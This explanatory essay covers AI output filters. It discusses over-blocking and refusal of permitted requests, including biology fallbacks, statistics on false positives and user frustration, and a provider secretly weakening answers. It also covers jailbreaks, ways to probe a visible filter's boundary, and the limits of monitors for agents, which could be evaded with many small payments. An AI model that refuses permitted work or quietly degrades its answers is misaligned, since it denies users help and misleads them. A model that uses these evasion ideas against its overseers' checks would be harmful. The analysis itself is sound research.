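Anthropic therefore used what it calls a *safety margin*, deliberately blocking requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains the idea for the cybersecurity classifiers, where the margin was much larger than in any earlier launch. The margin also gives some protection against *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get around the safeguards. A jailbreak that moves the boundary only slightly gives the user access to harmless material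 inside the margin, not to the material Anthropic most wants to protect. Under the cost rule above, Anthropic had set *M* very high and lowered its threshold to match.

Business Insider's *Anthropic Claude Fable 5 Safeguards Block Requests on Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that Claude switched from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 when asked about the different types of cancer and how misinformation on cancer spreads online. Other users complained of blocks involving sheep RNA data, résumé editing and a shopping list, according to Developments Today's *A powerful model lands with an immediate usability problem*.

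Published estimates of how much traffic the safeguards affected differ by a factor of 100. Developments Today says about 0.05% of queries were affected and attributes the figure to Anthropic. Anthropic's launch announcement says the safeguards trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average. Both figures could be true, because a session can contain many queries, but if 5% of sessions triggered the safeguards once each, sessions would have to average 100 queries for 0.05% of queries to be affected. A simpler explanation is that someone read the fraction 0.05, which equals 5%, as a percentage. Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes a third figure from Anthropic, about 0.03% of traffic, but it applied only to the safeguard against building advanced AI models.

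Anthropic's figure of less than 5% is the one to use, but it covers all the classifiers together and gives no separate rate for biology. It also averages over all users, including the many who never ask about biology. A biology student could have seen a fallback in almost every session with Fable 5, even though a lawyer might have used it for a month without seeing one. Artificial Analysis, whose outside testing involved more science than ordinary use, recorded fallbacks on about 8% of its tasks.

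Three days after the launch, Anthropic suspended the model because of a US export order prompted by a report about cybersecurity. The model returned on 1 July with the biology restrictions still in place and a new cybersecurity classifier. The classifier blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also flagged harmless programming requests more often.

On 7 August, Anthropic announced narrower biology safeguards. It had rewritten the classifier's constitution, or written rules, to describe harmless uses in much more detail. Experts inside and outside the company commented on the changes. Anthropic then retrained the classifier and checked that it still generally blocked harmful and dual-use research. Users could expect far fewer fallbacks when they asked about symptoms, laboratory results or school biology, and doctors could get more help with clinical work.

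Anthropic has described the resulting improvement of about 85% in two ways. In August, it described a reduction in "biology-related fallbacks" across its products. In September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* applied the figure only to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. If there had been 1,000 biology fallbacks a day, 150 would remain under the August wording. If only 600 of them had come from harmless elementary questions, 490 would remain under the September wording, made up of 90 of those and the other 400. Anthropic does not give absolute rates, which would show which description is right, or say how many harmful requests the old and new classifiers missed.

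It is therefore impossible to say how much of the gain came from a more accurate classifier and how much from a smaller safety margin. Anthropic says that the classifier became better at subtle distinctions and that its boundary moved to allow more. The cybersecurity safeguards raise a similar difficulty. Anthropic says that users of Claude Code, its programming tool, can expect about 60% fewer interventions per session with Fable 5.1, but part of that drop came from a decision to allow searches for weaknesses in source code rather than from fewer classifier mistakes.

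After the August update, Fable 5 still sent requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a less capable model, by then Opus 5, even when they came from professional biologists. Fable 5.2, which followed in November, still redirects many biology queries in the same way, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Life scientists can apply to a verification program for access with adjusted safeguards. The program gives Anthropic information that a classifier cannot get from the wording of a question, because a vaccine researcher and someone planning an attack may ask for the same protocol.

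## Whether a perfect filter is possible

A perfect filter would block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one. A filter can easily do the first alone by blocking everything, or the second alone by blocking nothing. Real filters miss some forbidden outputs (false negatives) and block some permitted ones (false positives). Better engineering keeps reducing these errors, but for some rules no amount of engineering could eliminate both kinds.

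### Decidable rules

Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, connect the problem to *decidability*, a concept from the theory of computation. A rule is decidable if some program can correctly determine, for any text, whether the text breaks the rule. The program may take as long as it needs, but it must always finish. "No reply may exceed 500 words" is decidable because a program can count the words.

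The best-known undecidable problem is the *halting problem*, which is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Running the program is not enough to find out, because a program that has run for a year may still stop tomorrow. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can solve the problem for all programs. Suppose a program H could. A programmer could then write a program D that takes another program's code and uses H to predict whether that program would stop if given its own code. If H predicts that it would stop, D runs forever, and if H predicts that it would run forever, D stops. When D receives its own code, H's prediction about D is wrong either way, so H cannot exist.

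Amer and colleagues prove that if a model can produce any finite text, a perfect filter exists exactly when the rule is decidable. If a program can decide the rule, that program can serve as the filter. To prove the converse, suppose that an engineer has a perfect filter, which receives the prompt along with the reply. The engineer can use it to decide the rule for any text:

1. List every combination of a prompt and a *seed*, the value that fixes the model's random choices. Run the model on each in turn until it produces the text.
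2. Give the filter the text and the prompt that led to it.
3. Take the filter's verdict as the answer.

The search might take longer than the age of the universe, but it always ends because the model can produce every text. The verdict is correct because the text is a genuine reply to that prompt. A perfect filter would therefore make the rule decidable, so no perfect filter exists for an undecidable rule.

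A filter for an undecidable rule must also make infinitely many mistakes. If it made only 50, the engineer could add those 50 texts as exceptions and have a perfect filter. So a filter that catches everything forbidden by such a rule also blocks infinitely many permitted texts. Using a language model as the filter makes no difference, since a language model is also a program. Randomness does not help either, because a filter that decides partly by chance is still wrong at least half the time on some output.

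Testing filters has a similar limit. If a rule forbids infinitely many texts, no program can take the code of any given filter and always determine whether the filter catches them all. This is true even of a ban on a single word, though people can still prove that a particular filter works.

### Rules about wording and rules about behaviour

A bank that wants to block every reply containing "Project Kestrel-9" can have a perfect filter. A simple program can read each reply once and find the phrase if it is there. AOL's filter also enforced its rule correctly when it blocked Scunthorpe, but the rule did not describe what AOL wanted to block.

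Suppose the rule is that a model must not write a program that would ever delete the user's files. Consider a program that searches for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and deletes the files if it finds one. According to Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742, there is no such number. To classify this program correctly, a filter has to be right about the conjecture. More generally, a programmer can take any calculation that leaves the files alone and add an instruction to delete them when it finishes. The resulting program deletes the files if and only if the calculation finishes, so a perfect filter for this rule would solve the halting problem.

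Rice's theorem, published in 1953, extends this to almost every rule about what programs compute. Amer and colleagues adapt it to rules about the actions a program performs, since a program can do damage without ever finishing. A rule that judges programs only by their actions is undecidable unless it forbids all programs or none. A time limit can make such a rule decidable. For example, one can check whether a program deletes files within its first million steps by running it for a million steps on an isolated computer.

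Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, had already applied Rice's theorem to language models. They distinguish *syntactic* rules, such as a ban on slurs from a given list, from *semantic* rules, such as a ban on instructions for illegal activities. They conclude that no filter can always judge correctly what a program in a model's input or output does. They acknowledge that the theorem does not strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory, but the long struggle to detect computer viruses suggests that the problem is also hard in practice. They also argue that what a text conveys depends partly on what the reader knows, which a filter cannot check from the text alone.

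The undecidability proof covers descriptions of programs, so it does not show that a rule against hate or harassment is undecidable. Amer and colleagues consider a rule closer to ordinary language, which forbids messages that lead the recipient to do something harmful. They prove that this rule is undecidable if the recipient can carry out any program exactly, with unlimited time and memory. No person can do that, and Amer and colleagues stress that their result is not a theorem about persuasion. A rule against false statements is undecidable even within arithmetic if the statements can involve both addition and multiplication, though it is decidable if they involve only addition.

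Hate presents a more basic problem because the theorem assumes a fixed set of forbidden texts. Until someone decides whether "They should learn the language if they want to live here" belongs in that set, a filter has no correct verdict to reach. A provider could settle every case by defining hate as whatever a certain classifier scores above 0.7. This rule would be decidable, and the classifier would enforce it perfectly, but users would still have the same complaints about its verdicts.

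### Finite replies and limited computing time

Every commercial chatbot has a maximum reply length, so it cannot produce every finite text and the theorem does not apply to it. For any fixed set of forbidden texts, only finitely many are short enough for the chatbot to produce, and a filter that checked each reply against a list of them would be perfect.

But if the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and the limit is 600 tokens, there are about 10³⁰⁰⁰ possible replies. The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, so nobody could store such a list. A particular rule may have a shortcut, as the rule about Project Kestrel-9 does. For an undecidable rule, Amer and colleagues prove that no single program can generate the right filter for every maximum length. They note that this does not imply that the filter for any one length needs a lot of computing resources.

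For real systems, then, the question is whether a filter can work in a reasonable time. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove that for any language model with sufficiently varied output, there is a second model, and a way of measuring harm, such that the second model's outputs are harmful but no efficient filter can distinguish them from the first model's. A filter counts as efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem, so it may run for longer than the model it checks. The proof assumes that certain calculations take a long time even on many processors at once. Cryptographers have decades of experience with this assumption, but nobody has proved it.

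Ball and colleagues designed both the second model and the measure of harm for the proof. The measure represents what a text eventually causes in the world, and neither the model nor the filter can consult it. Calculating it can take exponentially long, which is odd for a measure of harm, because a reader normally has to understand a text in a reasonable time to be hurt by it or to hurt someone with it. The researchers could make the measure quicker to calculate, but the theorem would then cover only correspondingly faster filters.

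Ball and colleagues also accept that output filters are trivial to build when harm is easy to recognize. A chemist can recognize a recipe for poison gas by reading it. Their example of harm that is hard to recognize is a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending that the company exclude clients with certain characteristics. The theorem is therefore more relevant to advice with remote consequences than to most of the content that providers now block.

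A separate theorem covers input filters that run much faster than the model. The theorems establish that some models cannot be protected by such filters, but they do not rule out very good filters for other models. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) therefore goes too far when it infers that the results should hold for "any filter-based alignment system".

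Ball and colleagues concede that their models may behave in contrived ways, but note that weaknesses once considered artificial have led to real attacks. In 2016, a thief stole more than $60 million through a supposedly theoretical flaw in programs on the Ethereum cryptocurrency network. Quanta Magazine reports that researchers inspired by this work obtained forbidden information from Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok because the input filters were less powerful than the models. The difference in computing power is therefore a real weakness in at least some products. An output filter might still have stopped those replies, since it can inspect the information itself.

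### Average errors and determined attackers

A filter can be wrong about infinitely many texts and still rarely make a mistake in use. Amer and colleagues show this with a filter that holds a finite list of permitted texts and blocks everything else, so it never passes a forbidden text. Because the probabilities of all possible replies add up to 1, a long enough list leaves out less than 0.01% of the permitted replies that the model gives, and a longer list can reduce this to any figure above zero. Nobody could compile the list, since someone would have to judge every text on it, but its existence proves that undecidability sets no minimum on a filter's average error. The theorem therefore gives no reason to think that the error rates in the previous section are close to a limit.

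A low average is less reassuring when some users are trying to defeat the filter, because they look for the rare texts on which it fails. Let *α* be the share of uses that come from attackers, *σ* the probability that an attacker gets a forbidden output past the filter, and *λ* the least harm that such an output does. Then:

expected harm per use ≥ *α* × *σ* × *λ*

If 1 use in 10,000 is an attack, 1 attack in 100 succeeds, and each success does at least 1,000 units of harm, the expected harm is at least 0.001 units per use, or 1,000 units per million uses. This calculation does not depend on the filter's average error on ordinary replies. It also applies to decidable rules, so a provider cannot avoid the problem just by writing a more precise rule.

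In June 2026 NIST, the US government's standards institute, announced a proof by one of its scientists, Apostol Vassilev, that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. The proof does not show how to find a prompt that works. Vassilev recommends that companies keep searching for weaknesses, update their guardrails when they find one, and prepare to limit the damage when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make new attacks cost more than attackers can spend, which is realistic for a filter because it does not require making attacks impossible.

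The US issued an export order against Fable 5 the same month because of concern that users could get around the model's safeguards. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic objected that applying the same standard to the whole industry would essentially halt the release of new frontier models.

If the standard was that nobody may ever find a way around the safeguards, Vassilev's proof supports the objection. It does not establish whether this weakness was serious enough to justify the order. Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* points out that the industry had no shared way to judge that. Amer and colleagues recommend that a rule about the meaning or effect of outputs specify a tolerated error rate and the kinds of use and attacker it assumes. No model could pass a test that required perfection, but a regulator could test a model against a rule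 of this kind.

### Monitoring actions instead of text

Some rules that are impossible to enforce perfectly by reading a program are easy to enforce while it runs. Amer and colleagues call a check on text a *guard* and a check on a running program's actions a *monitor*. A guard has to predict whether a program will ever delete the user's files, whereas a monitor can stop the program when it is about to delete one. The monitor prevents every deletion and never interferes with a program that deletes nothing, even one still searching for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture.

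The monitor must receive every action before it takes effect and be able to stop it, and someone must have listed the forbidden actions exactly. The list can include "delete a file" but not "do something the user will regret." Some harmful programs also perform only ordinary actions, such as writing a file, which is usually harmless but may do harm through the file's contents.

Monitors are therefore useful mainly for agents. A company could let an agent write any program but block every payment above $100, and this rule would hold no matter how deceptive the program was. An ordinary chatbot's only action is to show text to a person. If the rule is about what the text means, a monitor has to judge the text before delivery, which is the same problem a guard faces. Even for agents, the guarantee covers only the listed actions, so an agent that cannot make a large payment might still make many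 small ones.

### Whether judgment can be separated from intelligence

Ball and colleagues conclude from their theorems that filters outside a model cannot make it safe, and that an AI system's intelligence cannot be separated from its judgment. They argue in part that a filter less capable than the model may fail to understand what the model produces. If the filter is equally capable, the provider could use it in place of the untrusted model, and would also need a way to ensure that the filter was safe.

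The dilemma is less severe than it appears. Two equally capable models can make different mistakes, so one can check the other, just as one accountant can check another's work. Judging a text can also take much less ability than writing it. Many people who could not write a novel can recognize a racist insult in one. The tests of guard models described earlier support this, since the smallest Qwen3Guard-Stream scored almost as well as the largest. But those tests did not include a model built to deceive its filter, which is the case Ball and colleagues have in mind.

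A stronger reply is that filters only need to reduce risk. Suppose a model's training leaves it willing to answer 5% of harmful requests, and an output filter misses 10% of those answers. If the two kinds of failure are independent, only 0.5% of harmful requests succeed. An attacker who searches for prompts that defeat both safeguards will succeed more often, but the search takes time and gives the provider more opportunities to notice. Ball and colleagues show that external filters cannot guarantee safety in every case, but that does not mean filters add little.

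Providers can also use internal checks such as activation probes, which use the model's own calculations. The theorems cover filters that receive only text, so they don't apply to probes. Glukhov and colleagues also leave internal methods out of their analysis, though they doubt that anyone could guarantee that such methods would be reliable. Probes partly support Ball and colleagues, because they rely on the model's intelligence. But the provider trains the probe separately and can use it to stop a reply that the model would otherwise have completed, so some of the judgment remains outside the model.

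The argument against external filters is most convincing when a model's work is too advanced for anyone else to assess. If a model designs a protein and neither the filters nor the available experts can tell whether it is dangerous, a second filter with the same limitations will not help much. The provider then has to trust the model's own judgment, have the protein tested in a secure laboratory, or withhold the design.

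## What the user receives instead

When a provider withholds a reply, the user still sees something, even if only half a sentence. The table lists six things that could appear on the screen after someone asks how much of two household cleaners it would take to fill a room with poisonous gas.

| Result | What the user learns | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Silence, or a reply that breaks off | Very little | Whether a filter or a technical fault was the cause |
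| A stock message, such as "I can't help with that" | The system has declined | Which rule applied, and whether rewording would help |
| An explained refusal | Which rule applied | The withheld text, and exactly where the limit lies |
| A partial answer | Some of the information | The missing details, and sometimes the fact that any are missing |
| A weaker model's answer | A full answer, and its source if there is a label | What the stronger model would have added |
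| An answer weakened without notice | An answer that looks normal | The provider's intervention |

A user may get no explanation for a blocked reply because the developer forgot to provide one. In September 2025, when Anthropic stopped a streamed reply, the developer's program received the text so far and the code "refusal", but no message for the user. If the developer had not written one, the user saw only the partial reply. Anthropic now also sends a category, such as "cyber" or "bio", and a sentence of explanation that the developer can display. Both are empty when the block fits none of the named categories.

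Explaining why a completion was blocked helps an honest user decide what to do next. For example, if the message gives chemical weapons as the reason, a user who asked about mixing cleaners can reply that they have already mixed them and feel dizzy. The explanation also helps a dishonest user choose a cover story.

### Safe completions

An output filter can only pass or stop text that already exists, so a provider that wants to give users a useful partial answer has to train the model to write one. OpenAI introduced *safe-completion training* for this purpose with GPT-5 in August 2025. The model writes safe completions itself, as it does refusals, so neither counts as a blocked completion.

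OpenAI previously trained its models either to comply or to refuse, depending on how harmful the request seemed. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) illustrates the weakness of this method with two requests for the same electrical specifications for setting off a pyrogen, a material common in fireworks, from a distance. One reads like an engineering exercise, while the other begins "Tell me how to light a pyrogen at a distance." OpenAI's o3, trained this way, answered the first in full and refused the second in one sentence.

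GPT-5 declined to give the figures even for the first request, explaining that they could enable harm. It referred the user to safety standards, the manufacturer's data sheets and certified firing systems, and offered to write out the circuit with symbols in place of numbers. OpenAI's summary of the work, *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, points out that the person asking might be preparing a Fourth of July display or building explosives. A professional can get the figures from the data sheet, but so can a bomb-maker who has access to one. The partial answer therefore makes building a bomb harder but not impossible.

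The training has two stages. In the first, a model receives each request together with OpenAI's written rules for that subject. It then answers fully, gives general guidance without operational detail, or declines and suggests alternatives. Another model discards the unsafe answers. OpenAI then removes the rules and trains the new model on the remaining answers, so that it learns to apply the rules from memory.

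In the second stage, the model writes replies and two other models score them. The safety score, *s*, is 1 for a reply that follows the rules, 0 for a clear or severe violation, and somewhere in between for a minor or borderline one. The helpfulness score, *h*, also runs from 0 to 1. It can be high because the reply does what the user asked, or because it explains the refusal well and offers a good alternative. The reward is the product of the two:

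reward = *h* × *s*

These invented scores show the effect:

| Reply | *h* | *s* | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete dangerous instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Flat refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Refusal with useful alternatives | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| Fuller answer with one borderline detail | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 |

If OpenAI added the scores instead of multiplying them, the dangerous instructions would score 1.0, almost as much as the flat refusal's 1.1. Multiplication prevents that, but the last row shows that a small violation can still raise the overall score if it makes the reply helpful enough. The result therefore depends heavily on how strictly the safety model grades borderline details.

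OpenAI also changed its rule on illegal acts. The model may now describe common methods of car theft in general terms, as long as the reply doesn't make a theft materially easier. As in the spherical bomb example, the model still may not give even general information to a user who states a plan to cause harm.

### Results of the new training

Yuan and colleagues compared two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini, which they trained to differ only in their safety training. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which differ in many ways besides safety training. Each model responded four times to each of about 9,000 sensitive requests from ChatGPT traffic, and another model graded the answers.

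GPT-5 Thinking replied safely more often than o3, by 9 percentage points on dual-use requests and 10 points on malicious ones. In the controlled experiment, safety improved on dual-use requests and stayed about the same on malicious ones, though it declined slightly on malicious requests about illegal acts.

In the same experiment, the average helpfulness of safe replies to malicious requests rose by more than one point on a four-point scale. This is less impressive than it sounds because the scale gives a flat refusal 1 point and general safety advice 2. Replacing every refusal with such advice would raise the average by a full point without helping anyone with the task.

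The new method also made failures less serious. On 620 requests related to biological risks, 42.7% of o3's unsafe replies could have led to moderate or high harm, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's.

Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's rules, then compared replies to 2,000 requests related to illegal behaviour. In the controlled experiment, they rated 90% of the new version's replies safe and 87% of the old version's. They found the new version more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the old one in 30%; the rest were ties. They rated 90% of GPT-5 Thinking's replies safe and 85% of o3's, and found GPT-5 Thinking more helpful in 56% of comparisons and o3 in 32%. The controlled experiment is the better evidence for the training method, and it showed a much larger gain in helpfulness than in safety.

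For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's main safety measure is the *safe completion rate*, the rate at which the model's replies and actions stay within the rules. A flat refusal counts as a success, so a model that refused everything would score 100%. OpenAI measures unnecessary refusals separately. It tests the model on difficult conversations that earlier models handled badly, so the error rates do not apply to ordinary use. For agents, OpenAI grades the actions as well as the final message, because an agent could send a threatening email and then write that it cannot help with threats.

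Astra's answers can also depend on who is asking. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company trained the model to be more cautious with users it has flagged as potentially high risk. Two chemists could ask the same question and get different amounts of detail, and neither could tell this from their own answer.

### How users judge refusals

Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, asked 480 people in the United States to rate chatbot replies. Each participant put two prepared questions to each of four chatbots and imagined a motive for each question. For example, someone asking how to start a fire without matches might play a camper or a criminal who wanted to destroy evidence. One of the two questions got a full answer and the other got one of four kinds of refusal. This produced 3,840 ratings on scales from 1 to 7. The table shows how much the average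 rating for each kind of refusal differed from the average for a full answer.

| Kind of refusal | Helpfulness | Satisfaction | Transparency | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct refusal | −3.68 | −3.45 | −2.63 | +2.85 |
| Refusal with a reason | −3.08 | −2.68 | −1.10 | +2.31 |
| Refusal with an alternative | −2.79 | −2.74 | −1.77 | +2.27 |
| Partial answer | −1.42 | −1.41 | −0.94 | +1.11 |

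Giving a reason made the refusal seem much more transparent but only a little less frustrating. Users found partial answers far more helpful and satisfying, and far less frustrating, than any open refusal.

Zheng and colleagues designed the partial answers to be vague, with no indication that anything was missing. Participants nevertheless rated them slightly more transparent than refusals that gave a reason, presumably because many did not notice the omission. The ratings therefore measure perceived rather than actual transparency.

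This also limits what the study can show about safe completions. GPT-5's fireworks answer listed what it would not provide, so it resembles the study's refusals that gave a reason or an alternative more than its partial answers. Those refusals did much worse than the partial answers, but they also gave less of the requested information. A fairer test would compare two partial answers that were identical except that one said some details were missing.

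Partial answers lowered perceived helpfulness by 0.76 points for participants with a harmless motive and by 2.08 for those with a harmful one. A provider would want this difference, because general information about fire should be more useful to a curious camper than to someone with a specific crime in mind. Yet the models that developers use to score replies during training often ranked partial answers below every other kind of refusal. Training on those scores would push a chatbot away from the style that participants preferred.

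The participants were playing roles, and some of their questions were mild, such as one about the benefits of a balanced diet. None of them lost work or needed urgent help. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), which classifies the ways chatbots decline requests, cites a 2024 study by Wester and colleagues that also found brief denials more frustrating and less useful than informative ones. It also cites research on mental health support in which a refusal affected the user's relationship with the chatbot, an effect that ratings of single replies cannot measure.

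### Fallback to another model

A user whose request falls back from Fable to a less capable model usually gets a complete answer. In the Claude apps, Anthropic describes the process as follows:

1. A classifier flags the request.
2. Claude runs the request again on an Opus model in the same conversation. Biology, chemistry and AI development go to Opus 5, and offensive cybersecurity goes to Opus 4.8.
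3. A notice explains that the model has switched, and a label names the model that wrote the answer.
4. The conversation stays with Opus until the user selects Fable again.

Switching back to Fable may trigger another fallback to Opus, because the flagged message is still in the conversation. Anthropic suggests editing that message first. Opus has its own safeguards and may block the request too. If someone tries to make Fable reveal its private reasoning, the system blocks the request and no other model answers.

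Users can turn off automatic switching between models. A blocked request then pauses the conversation, and the user can reword the request or send it to a weaker model. This suits a programmer who would rather wait than have two models work on the same code.

The label correctly identifies the model that wrote the answer, but it doesn't show how much worse the answer is than the one Fable would have given. Opus 5 might explain the symptoms of food poisoning as well as Fable would but do much worse at designing a protein. A user who needs to ask may not know enough to judge the difference.

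By default, developers who build their own products on Fable get no fallback model, and their program receives a refusal with its category. They can instead request the model that Anthropic recommends for that category, or name up to three models to try in order. If Fable stops partway through a streamed reply, the next model continues from the text already sent, and a marker in the response shows where its text begins.

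For about an hour afterwards, Anthropic may send requests in that conversation directly to the second model. Those replies have no marker, because Fable did not decline them, but they still include the name of the model that answered. The developer's program receives this information. If the developer doesn't display it, a patient using a medical app built on Fable could get an answer from Opus without knowing.

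### Charges for blocked requests

Anthropic charges for some of the requests it blocks. If the block comes before any output, the customer pays if the reason was biology, AI development or an attempt to extract the model's reasoning, but not if it was cybersecurity or another harm. If the block comes partway through a reply, the customer pays for the input and the text already generated, whatever the category. If a second model provides a fallback answer, the customer also pays for that answer at the second model's price.

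Suppose a toxicologist attaches a 100,000-token report to a question, and a biology classifier blocks the question before Fable answers. She pays for Fable to process the report and then for Opus to process it again. Anthropic gives a credit for the part of the extra cost that arises because Opus cannot reuse Fable's stored processing of the report. If a cybersecurity classifier had blocked the question, she would pay only for Opus.

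The charges for blocked completions are meant to disrupt large-scale attacks on the safeguards. An attacker may need to send thousands of variations of a request to find one that gets through, which would be cheaper if blocks were free. Anthropic says it charges in the categories with the fewest false positives. But it counts much professional virology and toxicology as correctly blocked, so a low false positive rate doesn't mean that few legitimate scientists pay.

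### The dispute over hidden weakening

Fable 5's original safeguard against building advanced AI models weakened answers without telling the user. The safeguard covered work such as designing AI chips or the systems that train large models across many computers. Anthropic disclosed this in the model's system card, and the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) reproduced the passage, which Anthropic has since replaced.

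Anthropic listed three ways to weaken the answers: changing the prompt before the model processed it, adding numbers to the model's activations to steer its output, or adjusting a small set of the model's parameters. In the revised system card, Anthropic reports that early prototypes of these methods caused repeated reasoning failures and signs of distress in the model, but that the released version did not increase those signs.

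Anthropic expected the affected 0.03% of traffic to be concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations. If those organizations sent an average amount of traffic, Fable would have weakened at least 30% of their answers. The share would be lower if they sent more than average, as AI companies probably do.

Anthropic gave two reasons for the restriction. It feared speeding up other developers who might lack comparable safeguards, though it was uncertain how serious this risk was. It also wanted to enforce its existing ban on using Claude to build competing models, which was part of its terms of service, against the companies most willing to break it.

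Criticism began within hours of the model's release on 9 June. Some people objected to the secrecy. Goldman quotes Nathan Lambert, who researches openly available models, calling it "appalling" to lose access "in an under the table fashion." Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology, called the policy "secret sabotage" and thought it strengthened the suspicion that AI companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly.

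Others objected to the restriction itself. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast.ai, complained that Anthropic would advance the technology and concentrate power by using its best model for AI research while hindering everyone else. In a post quoted by Fortune (2026), he proposed that the leading company instead give up using its top model for this research and let others use it.

Anthropic backed down on 10 June and announced that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, as flagged biology and cybersecurity requests did. The change addressed the complaint about secrecy but not Howard's. Fable still redirects the same kinds of request, now to Opus 5.

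### Whether concealment is justified

A second post by Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument for concealment, which was that users can probe a visible safeguard. Suppose an attacker writes 1,000 versions of a request and ranks them from clearly permitted to clearly forbidden. If the filter blocks everything beyond a certain point, the attacker can find that point in ten attempts, because each visible result rules out half of the remaining versions and 2¹⁰ is 1,024. A visible filter therefore needs a wider safety margin than a hidden one, so it interferes with more harmless requests. Anthropic also said that it could release a hidden safeguard sooner.

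This advantage may not last. An AI company can run the code it receives, measure how well it works and compare it with another model's. The system card's disclosure of the policy also gave companies a reason to check. People with no reason to suspect that Fable had flagged them, including those it flagged by mistake, would be the least likely to discover the weakening.

The argument against concealment is that it deceives the user even if every sentence in the answer is true. Someone who asks for help and receives an ordinary-looking answer will assume it is a real attempt to help. The provider knows this is false and relies on the user believing it. Disclosure on one page of a long report does little to change this, because it doesn't tell the user which answers are affected. A user who isn't notified also doesn't know there is a decision to contest.

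The damage extends to answers that Fable did not weaken. Models make ordinary mistakes, and an engineer who finds one in a plan for training a model could not tell whether it was deliberate. A researcher measuring Fable's performance on such tasks could publish a wrong result for the same reason.

Anthropic had accepted visible blocks and many false positives to guard against biological weapons. It is hard to see why the less certain danger from AI development justified secrecy when the danger from biological weapons did not. Anthropic warned that users might see more false positives from the visible safeguard while the company refined its classifiers. But an unnecessary fallback does an engineer far less harm than a secretly weakened answer, which could waste weeks of work.

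## How chatbots differ from search suggestions, keyboards and social media

Search engines, phone keyboards and email programs were withholding suggested words years before ChatGPT appeared. If Google leaves a phrase out of the suggestions under its search box, the user can type the phrase anyway and get the same results. A chatbot user who gets no answer is worse off, because the answer was what they wanted. Social media companies also withhold text, but that text usually comes from a person who chose to publish it.

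| Setting | Who wrote the source text? | Who asked for the completion? | Who sees it? | What can the user do without it? | Who answers for it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search suggestion | Other searchers | Nobody | Many people who type the same words | Type the rest and get the same results | The search company, in Germany after a complaint |
| Keyboard or email suggestion | Authors of the training text, often including the user | Nobody | The user, then the recipient | Type the words | Mainly the user |
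| Code suggestion | Programmers whose code the model learned from | The programmer, or nobody if it appears unprompted | The programmer, then others who use the code | Write the code | Mainly the programmer or employer |
| Social media post | The user | Nobody | Followers or the public | Appeal or post elsewhere | The user, and sometimes the platform once it knows |
| Private chatbot reply | The model, trained on many people's text | The user | At first, only the user | Reword the request, try another model or write the text | Unsettled, but possibly the provider |
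| Public chatbot reply | The model, often drawing on other users' posts | Usually one user | Anyone on the site | The same as for a private reply | The provider, according to one German court |

The last column simplifies laws that differ between countries.

The sentence "Muslims are parasites" is hateful under the definitions of Microsoft, Google and OpenAI, and it could appear in a chatbot's reply, a search suggestion, a keyboard prediction or a social media post. Because the words are the same in each, any difference in how a company should treat them must come from the setting.

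### How search engines suppress suggestions

When someone types "muslims are" into a search engine, the software looks for common past searches that match. Google also considers the user's language, location and earlier searches, and whether interest in a topic is rising. If enough people have searched for "muslims are parasites", the phrase becomes a candidate suggestion, even if some of them only wanted to know who had said it.

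A small group can also manipulate search suggestions, especially for rare searches. Miller and Record's *Responsible epistemic technologies* describes a 2013 Israeli defamation case in which the plaintiff's lawyers got Google to suggest "takes chocolate milk" after the judge's name. The lawyers said they could just as easily have made it suggest "takes bribe".

*On the Social and Technical Challenges of Web Search Autosuggestion Moderation* (Hazen, Olteanu and colleagues, 2020) explains how search engines remove unwanted suggestions. A blocklist containing the word "scum" would block "what is pond scum" along with insults. A list of whole queries avoids this and lets a moderator remove a reported suggestion immediately, but an entry for "muslims are parasites" would not stop "muslims are all parasites".

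Templates cover more variations. The software identifies a person's name in the query and uses a list of insults to check whether the query fits a pattern such as "why is [person] so [insult]". Searches average only four or five words, so a modest number of templates can cover the most common abusive ones. Longer or unusual wordings still get through. Trained classifiers catch more of those but also wrongly flag more harmless searches.

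Removing some bad suggestions can promote others. Suppose 20 hateful searches begin with "muslims are" and the filter catches 90% of them. It removes those 18, and the two it missed may move to the top of the list. An *N-strike rule* prevents this by suppressing every suggestion for a phrase if the filter finds at least N problematic ones near the top of the original list. With N set at 3, the rule would apply here if at least three of the 18 were near the top.

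Hazen and colleagues observed that neither Google nor Bing offered any suggestions after "muslims are", "jews are" or "catholics are". An N-strike rule would produce this result, but an outsider cannot tell whether one was responsible. Suppressing every suggestion also removes harmless ones such as "muslims are monotheists".

Filters block other harmless suggestions because they look like insults. "Prince william trash" probably refers to rubbish collection in Prince William County, Virginia, and "stupid girl jennifer nettles" refers to a song. Checking a query against a database of places, businesses and artistic works can prevent some of these mistakes.

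Even correct removals can distort a list of search suggestions. In an example from Hazen and colleagues, the suggestions for a divisive public figure at first include "is a liar", "is evil" and "is wrong". After filtering, they include "is right", "is awesome" and "is great", so a mostly abusive list becomes a flattering one. Hazen and colleagues suggest removing praise as well, so that only neutral searches remain.

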